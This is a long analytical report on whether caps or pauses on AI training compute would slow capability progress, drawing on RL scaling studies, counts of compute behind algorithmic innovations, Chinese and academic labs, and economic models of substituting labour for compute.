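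If the model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^{16}$, which is 81% when $p$ is 10% but only 1.6% when $p$ is 0.1%. Nearly all the compute used to train a weak model this way is therefore wasted, unless the developer finds easier problems for it to start on.

DeepSeek's early experiments fit this account. It first tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion, and neither improved meaningfully on the AIME mathematics benchmark. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only when it moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and it advises other researchers to use large models when testing this kind of training.

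An appendix to the same paper weakens that advice. DeepSeek also trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and its AIME 2024 score rose to 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. So seven billion parameters can be enough if the model already knows the subject well. The threshold seems to depend on how often the base model succeeds, which its size only partly determines.

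Better methods also produce stronger models from the same base model. *DeepSeek-R1* and *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* report the following scores, all for models built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base.

| Training after pretraining | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 47.0% |
| SRPO, a later method | 50.0% |
| VAPO, another later method | 60.4% |
| Distillation from R1 | 72.6% |
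| Distillation from R1, then more reinforcement learning (Skywork-OR1) | 79.7% |

All of these results appeared within a few months, without any new pretraining of the base model. The last model roughly matched R1, which has about 20 times as many total parameters. A per-run cap would not prevent this sort of progress, although the biggest single improvement needed a large teacher model.

A larger base model also makes reinforcement learning more efficient. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a large mixture-of-experts model surpassed the performance of a much smaller eight-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* (tmychow) cites similar evidence from open-source projects, along with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive,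 that models were scaled up because they weren't yet smart enough for training on human feedback to work.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that larger models learn mathematics more efficiently, but that each increase in size helped less than the last. This suggests that a pause on larger base models would slow progress less than a simple extrapolation implies. However, the paper's main series of models seems to have stopped at 14 billion parameters, going by the description in *Learning from Less* (2026), so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

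Forethought thinks it rather likely that the gains from reinforcement learning depend strongly on scale, but acknowledges that nobody has measured its compute-equivalent gain across model sizes. Measurement is difficult partly because reinforcement learning is probably most valuable for improving performance on tasks unlike those in training, and there is no agreed test for that. The scale threshold would be a minor obstacle during a pause, because existing frontier models are well above it. It is harder to determine how much more these models could gain before they needed a stronger base.

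### How far ahead developers can predict reinforcement learning

Scores on checkable tasks can't go above 100%, so a power law like the one for pretraining loss doesn't fit them well. Khatri and colleagues used an S-shaped curve instead:

$R(C) = R_0 + \dfrac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^B}$

Here $R$ is the share of problems solved after $C$ units of reinforcement learning compute, $R_0$ is the share at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. The model reaches half of its total gain at $C_{\mathrm{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply $R$ rises.

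The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and correctly predicted the score at 100,000. For the larger mixture-of-experts model, it predicted the result at 45,000 hours from the first 16,000. Each forecast covered a two- to threefold increase in compute within a single run of one model, so neither shows that a developer could predict how well reinforcement learning would work on a base model ten times larger.

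The study gives some support for choosing methods using little compute. The team tested its options in runs of up to 16,000 hours, and the resulting recipe stayed stable in a run six times longer. But the study also found several cases in which the option that did better early on did worse later. Small batches looked better at first but fell behind, and allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the performance ceiling. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61% with an early version of the recipe, but made little difference to the same model with the final version.

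None of these experiments needed frontier-scale compute. The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, which is a few times 10²³ FLOP at realistic chip efficiency. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP per run would therefore have allowed all of them.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data extremely well. Their forecasts were highly reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. Twice the compute is a very short range compared with the four orders of magnitude over which OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss.

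On the S-shaped curve, a developer who kept training the same model during a pause would eventually reach its ceiling and have to find a better method, whereas on the simpler law, progress would continue for as long as the developer could keep doubling the compute. According to the study, the plateau usually appears far beyond the point where most developers have to stop, so short runs can't settle which law applies. Developers would probably reach some other limit before they ran out of problems, since the study of mathematics models found that training on the same problems up to about 25 times worked nearly as well as using new ones.

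### Two years in which pretraining grew slowly

The period from 2024 to 2025 is a partial test of what happens when developers stop scaling pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that 18 months of gains therefore came from post-training alone. Epoch AI scores these models on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

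| Model | Release | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to make progress through a much larger pretraining run. The model gained about 9 points over GPT-4o, while GPT-5 gained 21. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT generations had each grown about a hundredfold. GPT-5, however, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute.

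Capabilities still improved faster. Since September 2024, the best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have gained 14 points a year on the index, compared with 6 for other models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that progress accelerated by 90% in April 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four measures. Both link the speed-up to reasoning models, but the timing matches only loosely, since OpenAI released the first of those models five months after April 2024.

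This is weaker evidence than it first appears that a cap on pretraining would hardly slow AI, because companies were increasing other kinds of compute very quickly. Until 2024, according to Epoch AI, developers typically used about a hundred times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. That left room for two tenfold increases before post-training used as much compute as pretraining. Khatri and colleagues report more than one such increase between o1 and o3 alone, and a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said early that year that they couldn't keep up this growth for more than one or two years. If a pause began now, much of that room would already be used.

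Compute for experiments also grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A cap on the compute used in each training run might allow that growth to continue, but a cap on total compute would stop it.

Companies were also still free to do large runs. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and could learn from it or use its outputs. Companies also scaled back when large runs were least attractive. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) describes reports of disappointing returns and a shortage of good text, and Epoch AI adds that post-training offered better returns and that OpenAI was short of time. A legal pause would apply even when another large run was the best investment.

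Later events give some reason to think larger base models still matter. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining, and the company's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since early 2026. The index has also kept rising, to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but because pretraining is improving again, the rise can't be attributed to post-training alone.

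The episode is good evidence that a new post-training method can drive fast progress on existing base models for a year or two. It is much weaker evidence that progress would stay fast through a longer pause, because reinforcement learning on reasoning was an unusually large discovery that came when hardly anyone had used much compute on it. Researchers might find another such method under a cap, but one example doesn't show how often that happens.

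### Whether post-training counts toward the cap

A rule that limits "training runs" has to specify whether post-training counts, and the choice matters more than it did when post-training was a hundredth of the total. Suppose a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP takes effect when the best model has already used 5 × 10²⁵. If the cap covers all the compute ever used to train a model, by anyone, no further training of that model is legal. If it applies to each new run separately, the developer can give the model 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, then give the resulting model another 10²⁵. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1-Zero used only 3.75% as much compute as pretraining. The same share for the model in this example would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well within the limit for a single run.

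A rule also has to specify how to count the compute used to generate text. In reinforcement learning, much of the work is the model attempting problems, and Khatri and colleagues assigned some chips to that and others to updating the model. A regulator who counted only the updates would miss much of the compute. But a developer could also have a model solve problems as part of its ordinary use, keep the correct solutions, and fine-tune on them later with little extra compute. To count the compute that produced those solutions, the regulator would have to trace where the training data came from. Epoch AI also raises, without settling, the question of whether the compute for a student model should include the compute used to train its teacher.

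Under the strict version of the rule, existing frontier models could improve only through better tools and more computation per answer. Developers could still improve smaller models, but would have to divide a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. This might work well, since Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute, though the figure is rough and varies by benchmark. Under the looser version, companies could keep training their best models throughout the pause, so the gains of 2024 and 2025 would be a more relevant precedent.

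## What has been discovered with limited compute

A cap on training runs would do little to stop new discoveries if researchers could make them with small amounts of compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated how much compute went into developing 36 methods used in two leading open models. Barnett found that about half of them could have been developed under a cap as low as the compute used to train GPT-2.

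### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett chose Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers had described the training in detail. Barnett used the technical reports on these models and their three predecessors to list pretraining innovations that the developers had used. For each innovation, Barnett then estimated the compute for every model trained for the paper that introduced it, including comparison runs, and added up the results. Barnett also recorded the combined speed of the chips where the papers gave enough detail.

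The Transformer was one of the discoveries that needed the least compute. Training all the models in the 2017 paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. A single H100 running at 40% of its top speed could now train them all in a little over a day.

FlashAttention, from 2022, took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It does the same calculation as standard attention but moves less data in and out of the chip's slower memory. Because the result is mathematically identical, researchers don't have to train a large model to find out whether quality suffers. ZeRO, from 2019, divides the data that training keeps in memory among many chips, so each chip no longer needs a full copy. Testing it took hardly any operations but needed many chips at once, with the combined speed of about 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP, and eight of those were, like ZeRO, better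 ways of organizing the same calculation.

Barnett's estimates give the following counts for different caps on the total compute behind each paper.

| Cap (FLOP) | Innovations that fit, out of 36 | Those from 2024 that fit, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 14 | 0 |
| 2 × 10²¹ (roughly GPT-2) | 21 | 0 |
| 10²² | 24 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 36 | 8 |

Barnett also found that a hardware limit of eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations. That result is weaker because the hardware is known for only 23 of the innovations, none of them from 2024. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

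A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have allowed the research in all 36 papers, even if it had applied to each paper's total compute rather than to each run. The research that used the most compute, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, was Meta's work on a method that trains a model to predict several tokens at once.

The GPT-2-sized cap would have allowed 21 of the 28 innovations from before 2024 but none of the eight from 2024. Excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP, compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of this growth. If the trend continues, median compute per innovation will reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might then slow progress.

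The trend doesn't show that finding good ideas now takes more compute. Researchers with more chips run larger experiments, and in Barnett's data chips and experiment size rise together. Researchers also want to test methods on models close in size to the ones that will use them, and those models were growing. A pause would stop the largest models from growing, which would remove part of the reason for larger experiments.

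### How far the count applies to a pause

Barnett counted the compute used in the paper that introduced each method, which often leaves out the larger runs that later confirmed the method. For example, the estimate for the Chinchilla scaling law is 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, but DeepMind then confirmed the law by training a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took nearly 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Barnett also took the methods from finished models, so the list contains none of the ideas that failed at scale.

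Papers also leave out most failed experiments. If a team uses nine times as much compute on failures and early trials as on the experiments it publishes, each innovation takes ten times as much compute as Barnett estimates. Seven of the 36 would then no longer fit under a total-compute cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A per-run cap would be much less restrictive, because each failure would count separately.

Innovations differ in value, which a simple count doesn't capture. In the MIT reconstruction of progress up to 2023, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 88% of the efficiency gain. A compute cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed the Transformer experiments but not the Chinchilla ones, at least as DeepMind ran them.

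Thirteen of the 36 innovations, including FlashAttention and ZeRO, are ways to do the same arithmetic faster or with less memory. They save time and money, but they don't help a developer limited to a fixed number of operations train a better model. Of the other 23, only nine would have fitted under the GPT-2-sized cap, but all would have fitted under a cap of 10²⁴ operations.

The list covers only open models and only pretraining. Closed laboratories have more compute and may have found methods that needed more of it. Barnett notes that post-training research may need less compute, since post-training used much less than pretraining, but that this could change as companies spend more on reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues suggest that this change has already happened.

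All of these omissions except perhaps post-training make the research appear to have used less compute than it did. However, Barnett's figures measure the compute researchers used when they had little reason to save it, not the least they could have used. Under a cap, they could use smaller models and stop weak experiments sooner, at some risk of stopping ones that would have succeeded. Barnett also expects that scarcity would shift researchers toward innovations that need less compute to develop and work well in smaller models.

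### A model in which progress stalls

Plenty of discoveries could still be worth little during a pause if they needed larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme version of this possibility. Their starting point is the usual assumption about capability $C$, the quality of algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$:

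$C = A \cdot T$

This equation treats every gain as scale-independent. The extreme alternative is

$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$

in which better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$. After that, capability stays at $T^2$ until somebody trains with more compute.

Suppose a pause holds $T$ at 100 units, while $A$ starts at 20 and triples every year. After three years the pause ends and developers immediately raise $T$ to 1,000.

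| Time | $A$ | $T$ | $C = A \cdot T$ | $C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the pause | 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| After 1 year | 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| After 2 years | 180 | 100 | 18,000 | 10,000 |
| After 3 years | 540 | 100 | 54,000 | 10,000 |
| After the cap lifts | 540 | 1,000 | 540,000 | 540,000 |

In the extreme model, capability grows normally for a year, then slows and stops. When the pause ends, it jumps 54-fold, compared with tenfold in the usual model, because the unused algorithms become useful all at once. A pause could therefore build up a large overhang even if AI stops improving during it.

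That jump depends on $A$ continuing to grow when better algorithms have no immediate use. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers short of compute would have no incentive to look for such algorithms and couldn't validate any they found. If $A$ had stopped at 100, the same increase in compute after the pause would have raised capability only tenfold, to 100,000.

The known cases of scale dependence are much milder than the extreme model. In that model, once $A$ exceeds $T$, the benefit from better algorithms rises tenfold with every tenfold increase in compute. Over the same increase, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM only about doubles, and the advantage of the Ant Group's mixture-of-experts design grows by about a quarter. Researchers also haven't found a compute level at which further improvements to algorithms stop helping. Cunningham and colleagues say the MIT results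 show conclusively that the usual model is wrong, but those results rest mainly on one comparison of architectures, which is too little to support so strong a claim. They offer the second equation only as an extreme case and don't fit it to data.

Cunningham and colleagues also give the main reply to this argument, which is that researchers may have found methods that work best in large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. Economists call this directed technical change, where the direction of research depends on which resources are plentiful. If compute stayed fixed for a long time, researchers might switch to methods that make ever better use of small runs. Cunningham and colleagues think academic laboratories already do this to some extent. They apply this reply both to a long-term shortage of compute and to AI that improves itself with fixed compute.

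How far researchers would shift to work on smaller training runs during a pause probably depends on how long they expect it to last. A company that expects the cap to end in a year has good reason to keep preparing for large runs, while one that expects it to last ten years would do better to improve the models it may legally train. This shift would make the pause less effective while it lasted, but might also reduce the jump in capabilities afterwards, because methods developed for small runs may not help much with large ones.

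### What Chinese laboratories have invented

Groups already short of compute offer a partial test of whether researchers redirect their efforts successfully. The US government began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a chip for the Chinese market that complied with the controls at the time. In 2025, Anthropic still spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

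DeepSeek has invented several methods with limited compute. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory. DeepSeekMoE uses many small experts, and another method spreads tokens evenly among them without adding a penalty to the training objective. DeepSeek also developed GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1. Researchers at another Chinese company introduced rotary position encoding in 2021, before the export controls, using about 10²⁰ FLOP. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 both use it.

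Barnett credits DeepSeek with five of the 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3. One of these confirmed a method from an American company, and another was DeepSeek's version of multi-token prediction, so fewer than five were wholly new. Barnett also warns that developers tend to cite their own work, which probably inflates China's share.

These inventions show that a company with much less compute than its rivals can make useful discoveries, but not that it can do so with small experiments. Four of DeepSeek's five inventions took between 9 × 10²² and 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than most of the other innovations on the list. The fifth, the method for spreading tokens evenly, took much less, at 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

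Chinese companies have also used their more efficient designs to build bigger models. In July 2026, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It was by far the largest open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at the time, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). The evidence for redirection would be stronger if researchers had given up on scale and turned to small models.

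A shortage of chips also encourages different improvements than a cap on FLOP would. Multi-head latent attention saves memory, and the low-precision arithmetic in DeepSeek-V3 lets each chip do more operations per second, but neither mainly increases how much a model learns from each operation. Under a cap on FLOP, companies with plenty of chips would have to look for other improvements.

Epoch AI doubts that a shortage of compute makes laboratories more inventive overall. Laboratories with less compute may be more willing to take risks, because a failed training run costs them less than it would cost a frontier company. But they can run fewer experiments and gain less from scale-dependent methods like the Transformer. Most of the best-known innovations, including modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

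This pattern could reflect talent as much as compute. Google's researchers needed only eight chips for the original Transformer experiments. Epoch AI estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A pause would stop the frontier companies' large training runs but leave them most of their researchers, so they might discover more under a cap than their poorer competitors do now.

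### How far behind the frontier they are

By most measures, the best Chinese models were three to eight months behind the best public American models in 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports the smallest overall gap near the end of the year. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Amazon is not short of chips, so these gaps depend on more than compute.

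Other estimates are mostly larger. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models from any country, it puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that Zhipu's June model was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In April, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

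In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that estimate for another Zhipu model, GLM-5.3. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends heavily on the test. scaling01 estimated that American models reached Kimi K3's score 1.2 to 1.6 months earlier on an index that gives a lot of weight to coding and agent tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. Predicting when Chinese companies will match the best American model gives a longer gap, with central estimates of almost nine months for both Moonshot and Zhipu. American companies may also have stronger models that they haven't released.

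### Discovery, copying and distillation

Chinese companies can save compute by discovering better methods themselves, copying methods from the frontier companies, or training on the outputs of frontier models, so a lag of a few months doesn't show how much they have discovered themselves. Of the three, Epoch AI finds that training on outputs probably gives companies with little compute the biggest advantage over those with more.

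Copying can be quick even when the original developer publishes little. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months. Its system scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. After OpenAI announced o1, several companies built their own reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. Knowing that something works saves developers much of the effort of finding out. However, MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need to do their own research.

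Distillation probably also helps developers with less compute a good deal. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, whereas DeepSeek used only about four billion to distill R1 into smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage severalfold but doesn't eliminate it.

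By a rough calculation, distillation could explain most of the catching up. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four to five times a year. If better methods add a factor of three, effective compute at the frontier grows about 13-fold a year. A laboratory with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would then be about 11 months behind. A lag of three to seven months means that it has made up a factor of roughly two to five in effective compute, which is about what Epoch AI expects from distillation alone. The true compute gap between individual models is uncertain, and training runs have not grown steadily, so original discoveries may also have helped close the gap, but this calculation does not show that they did.

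*On Kimi K3* (thezvi) describes Moonshot's Kimi K3 as "somewhat distilled" and further behind in pretraining than in post-training. Moonshot built its successor, K3.1 Pro, on the same base model with much more reinforcement learning (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Outsiders don't know how much of the improvement came from Moonshot's own methods and how much came from training on stronger models' outputs.

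Copying and distilling would help Chinese companies during a pause only until they caught up with the existing frontier. Their present rate of improvement is therefore better evidence of how quickly the gap would close than of how quickly the best models would improve.

### What university groups have invented

Universities usually have far less compute than Chinese AI companies, but seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list came from academic groups. British researchers introduced byte-pair encoding, which splits text into common pieces, and RMSNorm, a type of normalization. German researchers introduced AdamW. American groups contributed FlashAttention, context parallelism (dividing a long text among many chips), warp specialization (a way to divide work within a chip) and the practice of finishing training on high-quality data.

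Six of these seven would have fitted under the GPT-2-sized cap, compared with 15 of the 29 from industry. The exception is the work on high-quality data, which took 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP. Some academic work still needed a lot of hardware, such as the experiments on context parallelism, which required chips with the combined speed of about 400 H100s.

This is good evidence that people can find lasting improvements in small runs, but it is little evidence about the rate of progress. Three of the seven academic innovations save no operations. AdamW and RMSNorm both improved efficiency in the MIT experiments, but their gains were far smaller than a decade of severalfold annual progress would require.

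The list also can't show how well academics have adapted to having little compute. It contains only methods that developers of large models adopted, so a technique that made small models much better but failed in large ones would be missing. The NanoGPT speedrun is a better place to look for such techniques, though its contestants borrowed many of their ideas from elsewhere.

No existing group is in quite the position a frontier company would be in under a per-run cap. Chinese companies can put much of their compute into one large run, while universities can't afford large runs or very many small ones. A frontier company under a cap could do thousands of runs just below the limit, with better-paid researchers and much more hardware than either group has today. It would probably discover more than they do, but it could no longer learn from competitors training larger models.

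## Whether researchers and AI agents can make up for missing experiment compute

A cap would forbid some experiments. How far a frontier company's researchers and existing AI models could make up for them depends on how much research compute goes into very large runs and how well extra thinking can replace experiments.

### Where research compute goes

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of that paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went to test runs of many sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models it never released.

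This rough estimate relies on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research spending for 2024 at $2 billion. It then estimated what the released models had cost to train. The most expensive, GPT-4.5, probably took between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for three to five and a half months, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values in the middle of those ranges give about $400 million. Even if all the final runs had cost twice Epoch AI's estimate, other research would have taken about 80% of the money.

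MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeats the calculation with these figures.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
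| Zhipu AI | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one family of video models, and without it the share falls to about 12%.

These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a smaller share of operations. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix bugs. If experiments performed half as many operations per chip-hour as final runs, 90% of the spending would correspond to about 82% of the operations.

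A per-run cap would therefore free less compute for experiments than one might expect. If a company with OpenAI's 2024 budget gave up its final runs and spent the money on small experiments, its experiment budget would rise from $4.5 billion to $5 billion, or 11%. It would also save whatever it had been spending on experiments above the cap, but companies don't publish a breakdown of their experiments by size. Growth in the total budget could easily add more compute for experiments. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including the cost of serving users. Epoch AI estimates that this total is roughly triple OpenAI's 2025 budget. A per-run cap would not directly stop that growth, but it might make investors less willing to fund it.

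A cap on total compute would shrink small and large experiments alike. If it halved the same company's research compute to $2.5 billion and the company kept its final runs at full size, $2 billion would be left for experiments, 56% less than before. Even without any final runs, the company would have 44% less compute for experiments.

An episode at OpenAI in August 2026 suggests that chips would not stay idle for long under a per-run cap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and moved work on models of that class to more secure systems. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%. The increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by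 only about 2%. However, this was only one week at one company, and the figures don't show whether the replacement work was as useful.

### Replacing compute with labour

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research with a standard formula for research effort:

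$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$

Here $K$ is research compute, $L$ is the labour of people or AI systems, $\gamma$ is the weight on compute, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

Suppose compute and labour have equal weights, compute stays fixed at 1, and labour rises from 1 to 10. With an elasticity of 0.5, both exponents inside the brackets are −1, so research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. The compute term stays at 0.5 however much labour the company adds, so effort can never exceed 2.

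| Elasticity | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour | Labour needed to offset a halving of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | No amount is enough |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 2 times |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 1.7 times |

If the elasticity is below 1, compute and labour are complements, and a shortage of either eventually holds back research. If it is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other. The last column covers a cap on total compute, where the elasticity determines whether hiring people or running more AI agents could restore the old pace at all.

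The ceiling also depends on the weights. If compute had a weight of a quarter instead of a half, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would be 4. Progress may also rise more slowly than research effort, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu allow for this separately.

### Estimates from four companies

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four companies responded to changing prices. Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the price of compute and the amount of compute used for research. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute and staff are probably good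 substitutes.

That is what the companies did, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. On this estimate, a company could make up for a large loss of experiment compute by adding labour.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. They replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

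$E = x\,\dfrac{K_{\mathrm{res}}}{K_{\mathrm{train}}}$

$K_{\mathrm{res}}$ is research compute, $K_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the compute used to train the company's models, and $x$ accounts for extrapolation from smaller experiments. If researchers can trust experiments a thousandth of the full size, $x$ is 1,000. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. The elasticity can't be negative in this formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

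The result reverses because the two versions measure the price of compute differently. The first uses the price of an arithmetic operation, which fell sharply while wages rose. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew much faster than computation got cheaper. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. With the first price, they were shifting toward the input that had become cheaper, as one would expect if compute could replace researchers. With the second, they were spending more on the input that had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without it.

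Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Companies rarely say how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant fraction would give the same estimates, so Epoch AI's very different split doesn't by itself undermine them. But assuming a constant fraction is a serious problem for the second estimate, because it makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

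The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of compute is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar, but this change takes the estimate below 1, the threshold under which compute is a bottleneck.

Even if near-frontier experiments are indispensable, as in the second version, a per-run cap would mainly hold back preparations for larger models and might speed up work on smaller ones. Suppose a company has 10²⁷ FLOP a year for experiments. If its final runs also take 10²⁷ FLOP, it can run one full-size experiment a year. Under a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP per run, it can run a hundred experiments at the largest size allowed, and more each year if it keeps buying chips. However, it could not run any full-size experiments to test a method meant for a 10²⁷ FLOP run after the pause.

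### Replies to the bottleneck argument

Tom Davidson thinks that a shortage of compute would slow research less than low elasticities imply. Estimates below 1 usually come from other industries, where economists observe fairly small changes in the mix of workers and equipment. Applying them to AI research assumes that the same formula holds when labour grows a hundredfold or a thousandfold. If labour and compute have equal weights and the elasticity is 0.5, an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could at most double the pace of research without more compute, which Davidson finds hard to believe.

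This is a good reason to doubt that the ceiling is as low as 2, though it doesn't show how high the true ceiling is. The formula could be roughly right for the modest increases in labour that a company could manage in the first year of a pause, but badly wrong for larger increases.

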